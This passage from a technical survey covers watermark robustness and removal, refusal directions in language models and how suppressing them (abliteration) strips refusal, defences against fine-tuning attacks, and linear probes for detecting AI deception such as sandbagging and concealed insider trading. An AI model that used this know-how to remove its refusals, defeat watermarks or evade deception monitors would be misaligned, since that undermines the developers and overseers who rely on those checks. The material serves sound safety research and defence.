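| −74 | +1 | −71 | −74 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 66 | +1 | 69 | 70 | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| 58 | −1 | 55 | 57 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| −51 | +1 | −48 | −52 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 47 | −1 | 44 | 43 | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Score** | | | | | **16** | **2** |

Without noise, the right pattern would score 8 × 3 = 24, while the average score over all possible patterns is zero. But eight coefficients are too few for a reliable test, because 14 of the 256 possible patterns score 16 or more on these differences.

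With 1,000 coefficients, the test works even when the noise is much stronger than the mark, because the key lets the owner add up the weak evidence from each one. Suppose the noise in each coefficient has a standard deviation of 10, more than three times the strength of the mark. The right pattern then scores about 3,000. A wrong one scores about zero, with a standard deviation of 330, so a threshold of 1,500 is more than four standard deviations from either score.

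Suppose an opponent knows which 1,000 coefficients carry the mark but not the pattern. Someone with the key could bring the score to zero by changing each coefficient by 3. A pattern guessed at random typically has a cosine of 1/√1000, or about 0.03, with the right one, so the opponent would need changes about 32 times as large. Changes of that size, around 95 per coefficient, would ruin the picture. In the previous section, the typical cosine for a probe confined to 15 dimensions was about 1/4. A watermark's designer can make a random guess much less accurate than that by using more coefficients.

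In the patent's preferred version, the mark goes into a fixed number of the largest coefficients. Anyone can estimate which those are from the marked picture, although the patent describes the mark's locations as known only to the owner. The protection therefore comes from the mark's pattern. A 128-bit key leaves an opponent with up to 128 bits of uncertainty about the pattern, compared with less than seven bits for a random choice among a hundred directions. If a key leaks, the owner can use a new key to mark later pictures in the same region, so the scheme satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle even though the mark's location is public.

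In *Neural Watermarking*, Tarhini, Noirault and colleagues found that a neural network trained to add robust marks without a key left a nearly regular pattern that outsiders could exploit.

### Marks that look random without the key

A watermark is easier to add while a model is generating its output than to a finished picture. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token and then uses random numbers to pick one. A developer can replace these random numbers with a sequence generated from a secret key, so that the chosen tokens correlate slightly with the sequence. A detector with the key can later check the text for this correlation.

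Using the same sequence for every response gives a very robust mark, but it biases the word at each position in the same direction every time. Outsiders can notice this, and the responses become less varied. An alternative is to compute each bit of the sequence from the *ℓ* bits before it, using a keyed function. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) describes two problems with this. One wrong bit spoils every check that includes it, so the mark tolerates only an error rate well below 1/*ℓ*, and after about 2^(*ℓ*/2) samples some runs of *ℓ* bits repeat and correlations appear. A larger *ℓ* therefore hides the mark better but makes it more fragile. With *ℓ* = 20, the mark would tolerate an error rate far below 5%, and correlations would appear after roughly a thousand samples.

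Christ and Gunn's solution is the pseudorandom error-correcting code. An ordinary error-correcting code adds structure to a message so that a receiver can recover it after some symbols have changed. A pseudorandom code does this with structure that only the keyholder can see. For a simple mark, which carries no message beyond its own presence, it has three properties:

- *Robustness.* With the key, the decoder recognises a codeword after a limited number of errors.
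- *Soundness.* The decoder almost never accepts a string that someone chose without knowing the key.
- *Pseudorandomness.* Without the key, no efficient algorithm can tell a collection of codewords from random strings.

*Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) writes the robustness condition for a code that carries a message *m* as

*d*(*c*, *ĉ*) ≤ *τ* ⇒ Dec(*k*, *ĉ*) = *m*

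Here *d* counts the positions at which the codeword *c* and the received string *ĉ* differ, *k* is the key, and *τ* is the number of errors the code tolerates.

Robustness needs structure, while pseudorandomness means that nobody can find any. Christ and Gunn reconcile them with secret parity checks. Each check is a short list of *t* positions, and a string passes if it has an even number of ones in those positions. The encoder picks a string that passes every check and then flips a few of its bits at random. To detect the mark, the decoder counts how many checks a string fails. A random string fails about half of them. If a share *η* of a codeword's bits are wrong, the chance that it fails a given check is

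½ − ½(1 − 2*η*)^*t*

For example, take 10,000 checks of five positions each, and suppose that 10% of the bits are wrong, including those the encoder flipped. The codeword fails about 3,360 checks, while a random string fails about 5,000, give or take 50. For 10,000 checks, Christ and Gunn's rule sets the decoder's threshold at 4,000 failures, so the decoder detects the mark.

The length of each check, *t*, controls the balance between secrecy and robustness. An outsider can find very short checks by trying every possibility, while long checks let errors hide the mark even from the keyholder. With 20 positions per check and the same error rate, the codeword would fail about 4,940 checks, making it hard to tell from a random string. Christ and Gunn let *t* grow in proportion to the logarithm of the codeword's length, which is slow enough that the keyholder can still detect the mark and fast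 enough that an outsider can't easily search for the checks.

Pseudorandom error-correcting codes, whose codewords look random to anyone without the secret key, can provably withstand any constant error rate below one half. Their secrecy rests on standard but unproved assumptions, chiefly that noisy codewords from a random linear code look random to any sufficiently fast algorithm. When a language model's word choices follow such a code, outsiders cannot distinguish the text from the model's ordinary output with any feasible computation, even by comparing many samples. The watermark survives cropping and random substitutions, and also random deletions if the text has few repeated words. It needs text in which the model had real choices to make, because a word with no alternatives can't carry any of the signal.

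A watermark can therefore be both undetectable without the key and robust to a share of errors, at least under those assumptions. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) adds that codes of this kind are, in a formal sense, necessary for any watermark with both properties. If an opponent can also submit texts to the detector and see its verdicts, the code must remain robust even when the opponent learns from the decoder's answers.

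These proofs describe what happens as codewords grow longer, but a working system must use a fixed length. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, showed that with realistic parameters an outsider could detect the mark in about four million operations, a trivial amount of computing. Developers therefore need larger parameters or better constructions before they can rely on the secrecy described in the proofs.

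### How many errors a mark can survive

Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, established how far robustness of this kind can go. They reduce a watermark to a code whose decoder must meet two conditions. It must reject strings that have nothing to do with the key, and it must recognise altered versions of the codeword. For an alphabet of *q* symbols, the critical corruption rate is

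*α** = 1 − 1/*q*

This is one half for binary strings and three quarters for an alphabet of four symbols.

No code can meet both conditions when symbols are changed independently at a rate that exceeds this one by any fixed margin. The proof replaces every symbol of a codeword with a random one. Each random symbol matches the old one with probability 1/*q*, so on average a share 1 − 1/*q* of the symbols change. The result is a random string that is independent of the codeword. The decoder must reject this string to meet the first condition and recognise it to meet the second. No decoder can do both, however much computing power it has, so a longer key or a cleverer code cannot help.

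Allowing more false alarms does not help much either. Above the critical rate, a decoder that wrongly accepts an unrelated string with probability *c* misses an altered codeword with a probability that approaches at least 1 − *c* as codewords grow longer. For example, a decoder that wrongly accepts half of all unrelated strings would still miss about half of long altered codewords.

Francati and colleagues give a simple code that works below the critical rate. The secret key is the codeword, and the decoder accepts any string close enough to it. For binary strings of 10,000 bits, the decoder could accept up to 4,500 differences, so it would recognise the codeword whenever at most 45% of its bits had been changed. A string unrelated to the key differs from it in about 5,000 places, with a standard deviation of 50, so the chance of a false alarm is about one in 10²³. The code hides a mark poorly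 because it uses the same codeword every time. Christ and Gunn's codes reach the same limit for binary strings, and their codewords are pseudorandom.

The limit is on how many encoded symbols can be corrupted, not on how much the picture can change. Francati and colleagues tested a leading image watermark built on a pseudorandom code. Heavy compression visibly degraded the pictures and corrupted about a third of the encoded bits, yet the mark remained detectable. One routine edit left the pictures looking almost unchanged but corrupted about half of the bits and removed the mark. Under that edit the mark was a separable signal, even though its code can in theory be nearly as robust as possible. Cox and colleagues' advice about placement therefore still matters when the code is excellent, because the encoded bits have to depend on whatever the opponent wants to preserve.

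### When any good answer will do

An opponent may not need to preserve much of a generated text or image. Someone who steals a photograph wants that photograph, but a student who has a model write an essay will usually accept any essay that earns the same grade. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that an opponent can use this freedom to defeat a watermark even when the key stays secret.

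Their result concerns strong watermarks, which are those that nobody with limited computing power can remove without a significant loss of quality. A weak watermark only has to survive a stated set of changes, such as a limited number of edits. The proof that strong watermarking is impossible rests on two assumptions about the opponent:

- The opponent has a quality oracle, meaning some way to judge whether a response to a given prompt is as good as the original.
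- The opponent has a perturbation oracle, meaning a way to vary a response at random that has a real chance of preserving its quality. Repeated variations must also be able to spread across the whole range of good responses, at a practical speed.

Under these assumptions, an opponent can efficiently obtain an unmarked response of at least the same quality, without knowing the key or even which scheme the developer used. The secret pattern doesn't prevent this. The detector must rarely raise false alarms, so marked responses can make up only a small share of all good responses, and most of the responses an opponent might end up with are unmarked. In experiments, Zhang and colleagues removed the marks of three published text schemes. A GPT-4 judge preferred the marked originals only slightly, with average scores between −0.07 and −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1.

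Both assumptions can fail. Judging quality is hard for some tasks, although Zhang and colleagues argue that it is usually no harder than producing good work and will become easier as models improve. The second assumption fails when a prompt has only one acceptable answer, but then the model has no room to hide a mark. It may also fail if good responses fall into separate groups with no path of good responses between them. The theorem does not rule out watermarks that withstand opponents who can make only limited changes. Zhang and colleagues also note that weak watermarks remain useful for tracing a particular text or image.

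Whether a signal is required depends on what the opponent wants to keep. A mark spread through the important coefficients of a photograph is a required signal for someone who wants that photograph and lacks the key. A mark in an essay is separable for someone who would accept a different essay. A safety detector's signal is likewise separable if it is tied to one way of deceiving a user and another way would serve the model's purpose equally well.

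### Chosen and found signals

A watermark's designer chooses the signal, while a probe's designer has to find one that arose in training. The watermark's designer can choose from an enormous number of random patterns that the detector can identify with about the same accuracy.

In the linear model of the previous section, hiding a found signal has a measurable cost. If the probe's weights make an angle *θ* with the difference *μ* between bad and good cases, then

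AUROC = Φ( |*μ*| cos *θ* / √2 )

The narrow detector in that section has |*μ*| = √2 and reaches 0.84 when its weights point along the stable difference. A developer who turned the weights 60 degrees away to make them harder to guess would reduce this to 0.69. The secrecy gained would also be limited, because every useful detector must point partly along *μ*, and an opponent who knows *μ* therefore knows something about all of them. (A later section considers what developers gain by keeping deployed detectors secret.)

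How well a secret key hides a watermark also depends on the number of dimensions. A watermark's designer can use a thousand coefficients, far more than the 15 or so components of the earlier deception probes. Tarhini and colleagues point out that even watermarks with a secret direction become vulnerable when the network's internal space has relatively few dimensions.

Cox and colleagues' argument about where to place a watermark does not depend on a key, so it can also apply to found signals. They put their mark in the coefficients the picture depends on, and a developer can similarly look for a signal in computations the unwanted behaviour depends on. Cox and colleagues could choose the coefficients in advance because they knew roughly what a viewer needs to see, but the developer of a safety detector has to test whether the behaviour continues after the signal is gone.

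## Refusal directions: what safety training concentrates and what it spreads

Researchers have run that test most often on refusal. The single direction that Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 largely governed whether a model refused a request. One might expect this decision to be spread over many parts of the model's activations, since dangerous requests vary so widely in wording and subject. When the researchers suppressed the activations' component along this direction, models answered harmful requests that they had previously refused, and when they increased it, models refused even harmless requests.

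They found the direction with a difference of means, the calculation behind the mass-mean probe, applied here to activations from harmful and harmless requests at the same layer and position:

*r* = *μ*(harmful) − *μ*(harmless)

Dividing *r* by its length gives the refusal direction. Suppose two harmful requests on different subjects produce the activations (4, 3, 1) and (4, −3, 1), and two harmless requests on the same subjects produce (0, 3, 1) and (0, −3, 1). The averages are (4, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1), and their difference is *r* = (4, 0, 0). The second component varies with the subject and cancels out, and the third is the same for every request, so only the first separates the two sets. But the calculation cannot separate features that always occur together. Models refuse most of the requests they recognise as harmful, so *r* may mix the recognition of harm with the decision to refuse.

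### Why refusal became so concentrated

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) presents evidence that this concentration arises because most refusals in the training data begin with the same words. A robustness requirement is another possible explanation. Refusal has to work for every kind of harmful request, so training might keep only the features that all such requests share.

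When a developer trains a model to refuse, each example changes the final activation so that the refusal's first word becomes more likely. The change that would do this most directly is

*w*(first word) − Σ *p*ₖ*w*ₖ

Here *w* is the vector that the model's last layer uses to score a word, and the sum is the average of these vectors, weighted by the probability *p*ₖ that the model currently gives each word. If every refusal starts with "I'm sorry", the first term is the same for every example, and all the examples push in much the same direction.

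Labunets measured concentration by the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared strengths along all directions divided by the largest one. For example, squared strengths of 4, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 6/4 = 1.5. For the first words of refusals, the stable rank is 1 divided by the share of the most common word, so it is 1 if 80 refusals all start with the same word and 16 if they are spread evenly over 16 words. In OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, the activations of refused requests, measured relative to the average for harmless requests, had stable ranks of only about 1 to 3.

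To test the explanation, Labunets trained versions of this model to refuse the same 40 harmless chemistry questions, varying the number of different first words in the refusals from 1 to 16. Labunets compared the versions at similar refusal rates of around 60%. More varied openings gave a higher stable rank, and removing a single direction reduced refusal less. Since every version had to refuse the same questions, the difference came from the wording of the refusals, not from what the developer required. The experiment used one small model and did not test removing several directions at once. Labunets considers varied openings unlikely to be a complete defence.

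### From one direction to a shared core

Later work found more than one direction that controls refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, defined a refusal direction by its effects. Increasing the activation's component along it must make refusal steadily more likely, and suppressing the component must stop refusals of harmful requests without changing the answers to harmless ones. They then searched for whole regions of activation space in which every direction has these effects. The regions they looked for are cones:

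*r* = *λ*₁*b*₁ + *λ*₂*b*₂ + … + *λ*ₙ*b*ₙ, with every *λ* ≥ 0

The vectors *b* are perpendicular to one another and form the edges of the cone. Wollschläger and colleagues found such cones with up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the researchers added dimensions, and larger Qwen models supported more dimensions than smaller ones.

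Perpendicular directions can still depend on each other, because later layers combine them. Suppressing one refusal direction also weakened another that was perpendicular to it. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for directions that barely affected each other's strength at any layer, and found several. Each new one had less influence on refusal than those before it, but suppressing several together had more effect than suppressing one. This suggests refusal has more than one mechanism. The search used example responses produced with the original difference-of-means direction, which may have kept it from finding more distinct mechanisms.

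The later findings show that refusal has more than one direction, but it still appears to depend on a small part of the activation space. Two directions drawn at random from a five-dimensional cone have an average cosine of about 0.70, compared with the 1/64 that is typical of two random directions in the whole activation space of Llama-3.1-8B.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 categories of refusal to test whether refusals given for different reasons share a direction. Some categories concerned safety, such as hate speech and help with crimes, while others covered requests that were incomplete, exceeded the model's abilities or treated it as a person. One consisted of harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for different categories typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and some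 pairs were nearly perpendicular. Estimates of a single category's direction from different sets of requests agreed much better, with average cosines of about 0.96 to 0.99, so the differences between categories were not sampling noise.

Yet in Gemma, all 11 directions had much the same effect on refusals. Joad and colleagues used a test set on which the unmodified model refused half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones. Strengthening any one of the directions raised both rates to at least 92%. Any two directions would look alike at such high rates, but weaker settings also showed much the same trade-off between wanted and unwanted refusals. The match was less exact in other models, and in Qwen-7B the direction for incomplete requests had almost no effect.

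The choice of direction mostly changed how the model refused. In Gemma, the direction from requests that treated the model as a person produced refusals about what an AI system can do, while the direction from requests for professional advice produced refusals on safety or ethical grounds.

Refusal directions with cosines of about 0.5 between them could share a common control. If each direction is the sum of a shared component and an equally long component of its own, and all these components are perpendicular, every pair of directions has a cosine of exactly 0.5. Joad and colleagues found something like this structure with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A small core of features was active in refusals of every kind, and many others were specific to particular styles or subjects. Suppressing a direction estimated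 from all 11 categories also weakened refusal much more broadly than suppressing the direction for any one category.

This shared core roughly matches the narrowing argument's prediction for a model that has to refuse in many situations. But Joad and colleagues studied finished models, so their results cannot show whether making refusal more robust would shrink the core further.

### Latent adversarial training

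Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) tested the whole pattern most directly in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*. They compared models with and without an added robustness requirement, measured how concentrated refusal was in each, and checked how much refusal remained after they removed the refusal direction.

Adversarial training of a language model usually disturbs the embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens. Latent adversarial training disturbs the activations at a later layer instead. If *f* stands for the layers before the disturbance and *g* for those after it, the two methods minimise

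embedding-space: Σᵢ max L( *g*(*f*(*x*ᵢ + *δ*ᵢ)), *y*ᵢ )

latent: Σᵢ max L( *g*(*f*(*x*ᵢ) + *δ*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ )

Here *x*ᵢ is an embedded prompt, *y*ᵢ is the desired response, and L measures how far the model's output is from that response. For each example, the procedure finds the disturbance *δ*ᵢ, within a set size limit, that increases L the most, then adjusts the model to give the desired response despite it. The hope is that a model that withstands such disturbances will also avoid failures that nobody thought to include in the training data.

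Abbas and colleagues used three versions of Llama 2 7B: the standard chat model, one with further training in the embedding space, and one with latent training at the fourth of its 32 layers. For each version, they took 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests and subtracted the harmless activation from the harmful one, which gave 100 difference vectors. Singular value decomposition writes the table *D* of these vectors as

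*D* = *σ*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *σ*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

The *v*'s are perpendicular directions in activation space, in order of importance. Each *u* shows how much of the matching *v* appears in each pair, and each *σ* gives the overall size of that component. A component's share of the variance is its *σ*² divided by the sum of all the *σ*² values, so sizes of 3, 2 and 1 give shares of 64%, 29% and 7%.

They then removed refusal directions and counted how many of 520 harmful requests each model still refused. They used each model's own direction and those from the standard and latent-trained models.

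| Version of Llama 2 7B | First component | Second component | Refusals after removing its own direction | After removing the standard model's direction | After removing the latent-trained model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 49% | 5% | 20% | (own) | 11% |
| Embedding-space training | 44% | 5% | 38% | 24% | 14% |
| Latent training | 54% | 20% | 17% | 26% | (own) |

Abbas and colleagues conclude that latent training concentrated refusal, although they had expected the disturbances to spread it out. The first two components accounted for 74% of the variance in the latent-trained model, compared with 54% in the standard model. In their view, this concentration made the model more resistant to directions taken from other models but more vulnerable to its own.

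The first part of this conclusion needs some care because the first component's share rose by only 5 percentage points, and most of the increase came from the second. If both components contributed to refusal, removing a single direction should have left more of the refusal behavior in place. The second component may therefore encode something else, such as the kind of harm a request involves. The decomposition includes every difference between the harmful and harmless requests, whether or not it affects refusal.

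The extra vulnerability is even less certain. The latent-trained model refused 16.9% of requests after losing its own direction, compared with 20.4% for the standard model. Treating the two results as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval for the gap of about −1 to 8 percentage points, so the gap could be due to chance.

These two figures also come from removing different directions. When the same direction was removed from all three models, the latent-trained model kept the most refusals each time. With the standard model's direction removed, it kept 26%, while the other two kept 24% and 20%. With the latent-trained model's direction removed, it kept 17%, while the others kept 14% and 11%. Latent training produced a direction whose removal did more damage in all three models than removing the standard model's direction, but it did not clearly make the model weaker.

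The embedding-trained model seemed the most robust, with 38% of refusals remaining after its own refusal direction was removed. Removing the latent-trained model's direction from it instead left only 14%. The embedding-trained model's own difference of means had evidently missed much of what governed its refusals. A test that uses a poor estimate of the direction can make a fragile model look safe.

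The latent-trained model's direction also supports step 3 of the argument, because studying one model revealed where the signal was in two others. But all three were versions of the same model and so had nearly the same coordinates. An outsider with an unrelated model would not have this advantage.

The experiment used one small model from 2023 and one way of testing refusal, and only one of its two forms of adversarial training made refusal more concentrated. It therefore gives some evidence that requiring robustness can concentrate refusal, but very little evidence that this makes refusal easier to remove.

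### Which kinds of robustness narrow refusal

The effect seems to depend on which disturbances a developer trains against. Training with noise at an inner layer made the refusal signal in Llama 2 more concentrated, while training with noise in the embeddings slightly reduced the first component's share. Training a model to keep refusing when its main refusal direction is removed should spread the signal, because a signal confined to that direction would be lost.

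*An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) describes a defence of this kind, which trains models on extended refusals meant to spread the signal over more dimensions. Removing the refusal direction, informally called abliteration, cut refusal rates by 70 to 80 percentage points in ordinary models but by at most 9.1 points in the defended ones, which still refused more than 90% of harmful requests. Removal also reduced general ability more in the defended models, none of which remained fully coherent. Refusal had therefore become harder to separate from the abilities an opponent wanted to keep.

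*INSEP* (2026) points out that such defences still leave harmful and harmless requests easy to tell apart inside the model. Its own method trains the model to make the two harder to separate along the difference-of-means direction. This interferes with step 3 because the calculation then gives a worse estimate of the signal. It would probably also weaken any monitor the developer had built on the same direction. The embedding-trained Llama suggests testing a defence like this with directions from related models as well as from the defended model.

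Refusal can also spread across layers, rather than over more directions within a layer. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models of 8 to 9 billion parameters to refuse, using three methods on each. The first trained the model to imitate example responses, the second added written reasoning before each safety decision, and the third, ORPO, used pairs of preferred and rejected responses. In Llama and Qwen, training on reasoning made the refusal direction strengthen gradually through the network, while the other two methods made it peak in the middle layers.

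The models that spread refusal most evenly were not the hardest to mislead with adversarial prompts:

| Harmful responses to adversarial prompts | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 56% | 59% | 51% |
| Imitation | 48% | 44% | 35% |
| Imitation with reasoning | 45% | 39% | 37% |
| Preference pairs (ORPO) | 22% | 3% | 19% |

The preference-trained models did best for all three architectures, although they learned from a somewhat different set of prompts. They also refused about a third of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. So resistance to misleading prompts does not seem to require spread-out refusal. Someone who can only write prompts may find even a concentrated signal hard to influence.

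Nguyen and colleagues add that developers have reason to want refusal to be separable, so that they can correct it when it is too weak or too strong without damaging the model's other abilities. This was possible in Gemma, where accuracy on a general-knowledge test stayed nearly constant as they strengthened refusal. In the imitation-trained Llama, a similar adjustment reduced accuracy from 35.5% to zero. No method they tried produced refusal that was at once spread out, separable from general ability and correctable through small edits. Some conflict between these aims is to be expected, because separation makes refusal easy for developers to adjust and for opponents to remove.

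Comparisons between finished models give some support to concentration. *DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that models which represented safe and unsafe behaviour in compact, distinct subspaces tended to resist attacks better. Qwen2.5-72B scored 952 on the paper's measure of this structure and 87% on a test of resistance to attacks, while InternLM3-8B scored 285 on the structural measure and was less robust. But Qwen2.5-72B is nine times the size of InternLM3-8B and differs from it in many other ways.

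They also found that Gemma-3-27B's activations for safe and harmful requests were extremely far apart, and that the model was poor at judging borderline cases. But raw distances are hard to compare between models. Joad and colleagues had to shift activations 40 times as far in a Gemma model as in a Llama model to induce refusal.

### Why refusal is separable from the knowledge it guards

Refusal needs the refusal signal, almost by definition. But an opponent who removes refusal wants the knowledge behind it, and that knowledge does not depend on the signal. Pretraining supplies most of what a model knows before safety training begins. In the OLMo family, Labunets found little refusal and no effective refusal direction in the base model, but both were present after the first stage of instruction training. This stage taught the model when to decline, without erasing what it could otherwise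 have said. (A later section covers models that developers make safe without explicit refusals.)

Benchmarks support this account. Describing the 2024 results, Wollschläger and colleagues note that removing the difference-of-means direction usually has little effect on a model's general abilities. The main exception is TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Scores fell from 52.8 to 48.7 in Llama 3 8B and from 70.8 to 63.3 in Qwen 2.5 14B. A more carefully chosen direction reduced this side effect by 40% on average, so part of the loss came from an imprecise estimate of the direction rather than a real link between refusal and truthfulness.

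Recognising harm is also partly separable from refusing. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) found cases in which models complied with harmful requests even though a probe on their activations could still tell those requests from harmless ones with an AUROC of at least 0.85. A defender could therefore use a monitor that reads this recognition of harm to raise an alarm when refusal fails. The monitor would have its own location, separate from that of refusal, and an opponent would have to deal with both.

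### Many routes around a guarded direction

When a company lets customers fine-tune its model, training on any harmful examples in their data can also undo refusal. Defences often try to keep some part of the model from changing during fine-tuning. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested whether this preserves refusal. They measured a harmful score, the percentage of responses that a moderation model classifies as harmful.

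Keeping the parameters close to their original values did not work. In one run, the score rose from 8 to 73 while the distance from the original parameters stayed at about 0.9, less than half the distance that harmless training normally produces. Limiting the movement of the internal activations also failed. The score rose from 12 to 59 while the activations drifted no further. Lu and colleagues also restricted training to randomly chosen directions of change, and refusal broke down in every trial. Random directions in a space this large are nearly perpendicular, so there must be many separate routes to the same result, and a defence that blocks one harmful direction, or even several, leaves the rest open.

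Their own defence guards a place that all of these routes have to pass through. A model scores each possible next word *t* by multiplying its final activation *h* by that word's vector, *h·w*ₜ. However much the earlier layers change, the model can begin a harmful answer only if *h* favours the opening words of one. The company therefore saves the final activations that the original model produces for a few harmful requests, called anchors, and adds a penalty during the customer's training:

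total loss = customer's training loss + *λ* × average |*h*(anchor) − *h*(original)|²

With eight anchors, the average harmful score on four tasks was 5.7, compared with 70.7 for an undefended model and 25.1 for the best rival defence. Average accuracy on the customers' tasks stayed at about 78%. The defence depended heavily on the layer where the penalty was applied. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harmful score was 5.8 with the penalty at the last layer, layer 32, but 76.8 at layer 2 and 55.9 even at layer 30, because the remaining layers could compensate for the constraint.

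This defence also benefits from the concentration of refusal. A single anchor lowered the score from 67.8 to about 6, apparently because the model represents very different harmful requests in similar ways. Their final activations had an average squared distance of about 2.5 from the anchor, compared with 6.8 for harmless requests. If refusal were spread over many unrelated directions, one anchor would probably protect much less of it.

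The location of this safeguard is predictable because every model of this type has a final layer, but knowing the location does not help the training process get around the safeguard. However, the penalty works only while the company controls the training, since anyone training a downloaded copy can leave the penalty out. It also does not address attacks through prompts.

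## Deception probes: which activations carry over to new situations

Refusal is easy to find in a model's activations partly because training gives it a standard form. A model can deceive by concealing a trade, deliberately underperforming on a test or agreeing with a user who is wrong, and these behaviours share no standard form or opening words. Developers therefore collect examples of deception, look for activations that distinguish them from honest text, and hope that the same activations will identify deception in situations the examples don't cover.

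### How developers build a probe

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set out a recipe in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) that several later studies reused. Natarajan and colleagues, who trained 2,000 variants of it, describe the main steps:

1. Take a simple factual statement, such as one about blue whales being the largest mammals. Enter it twice as the model's response, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
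2. Record the activations at one layer and average them over the response, leaving out the last five tokens. The statement is still unfinished at that point, so the average reflects the instruction more than the truth of the statement.
3. Fit a logistic regression to predict which instruction the model received.

For an average activation *h*, the regression estimates the probability of the deceptive instruction as

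*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w·h* + *b*))

The fitting procedure adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until *p* is close to 1 for the deceptive examples and close to 0 for the honest ones. A score *w·h* + *b* of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a score of 3 gives 95%. A common choice for the alarm threshold is the score that only 1% of answers to ordinary requests exceed. (Developers also use probes to catch misuse and as signals in training, which later sections cover.)

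Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe achieved AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on scenarios quite unlike the training pairs, such as concealing insider trading, and caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found an error in how the released code set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so the correction does not affect how well the probe ranked the responses.

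Other tests supported the ranking itself less. Natarajan and colleagues applied the recipe to Gemma-2-9B on ten data sets and got an average AUROC of 0.689. The AUROC was 0.984 on a game in which the prompt told the model to lie, but only 0.374 on a set in which the model was pressured to contradict facts it knew. Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5. For detectors that use activations or word probabilities, the median was 0.81 to 0.85 when prompts told models to lie, and 0.50 to 0.65 on models that had learned to lie in training.

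### How few components carry over

A probe may fail on a new data set because the activations there contain no signal it could detect, or because it relied on the wrong part of the activation. Yoo and Skapars distinguished between these explanations for their role-play probe on Llama-3.1-8B, whose uneven transfer the first section described. They trained another probe on each of three new data sets, or targets, using only the 100 principal components of the role-play activations.

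| Target | AUROC of the role-play probe | AUROC of a probe trained on the target | Components needed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.936 | 15 |
| Insider trading, confirmation | 0.874 | 0.950 | 8 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 | 14 |

The high scores in the third column show that the 100 components contained the necessary information. The role-play probe had combined them badly.

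The last column comes from a greedy search that starts with no components and repeatedly adds the one that most improves AUROC on labelled examples from the target. It stops when no addition gains more than 0.001. The weights always come from the role-play data, so the target examples determine only which components the probe uses. This is the narrow detector from the earlier worked example, with a search to choose which weights should be zero. On examples held out from the search, its AUROC was 0.929 on the insider-trading reports and 0.832 on sandbagging, close to the scores of the probes trained on those targets.

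Simpler rules did not find these components. Taking the same number of components in order of variance worked only for the confirmation set, where transfer was already good. Taking those that the role-play probe weighted most heavily did no better than using the whole activation. Even taking the components that best separated honest from deceptive cases in the target worked poorly, with an AUROC below 0.5 on sandbagging. Some of these components probably separate the two classes in opposite directions in the role-play and target data, so the weights learned from role-play have the wrong sign for the target.

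The greedy search needs labelled examples of the new kind of deception, which a developer usually lacks. The alternative mentioned earlier, in which a language model judges components by their meaning, needs none. For each component, the language model was given the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, and rated from 1 to 10 how likely the contrast was to carry over. No component scored above 6, and the 19 that Yoo and Skapars kept scored 6 in both runs. On the insider-trading reports, these components reached an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.706 for ordinary transfer and 0.929 for the greedy search, so they closed 78% of the gap. On sandbagging they closed only 25%. The confirmation set left too little room for improvement to compare the methods.

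This experiment measures both the narrowing and how predictable its result is. Fifteen or fewer components were enough, but other sets might have worked as well, because the search stops at the first adequate set it finds. The chosen set also depended on the target. When Yoo and Skapars ran the search on each complete target, it chose 13, 7 and 14 components, and only five components appeared in more than one set. The signals that remain under a robustness requirement therefore depend on which new situations it covers, and an outsider who knows only that the developer wants to catch "deception" does not know which situations those are.

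The language model's partial success first helps the developer, who gets a better probe without any examples of the new deception. Yoo and Skapars didn't test an adversary, so we don't know how much the same knowledge would help someone evade the probe. They also used only one model and one layer.

### One place or several

Natarajan and colleagues compared 2,000 probes that differed in their instructions, factual statements, layers and choice of tokens. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the layer and the choice of statements each accounted for less than 3%. In a second model, Llama-3.3-70B, the wording of the instructions accounted for 71.0%.

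Natarajan and colleagues then wrote a pair of instructions for each of 16 types of deception, including bluffing, concealment and white lies. They compared the resulting probes with the generic one:

| Probe | Average AUROC on ten data sets | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Generic instructions | 0.689 | |
| Best single probe for all data sets | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| Best probe for each data set, chosen with hindsight | 0.797 | 0.108 |

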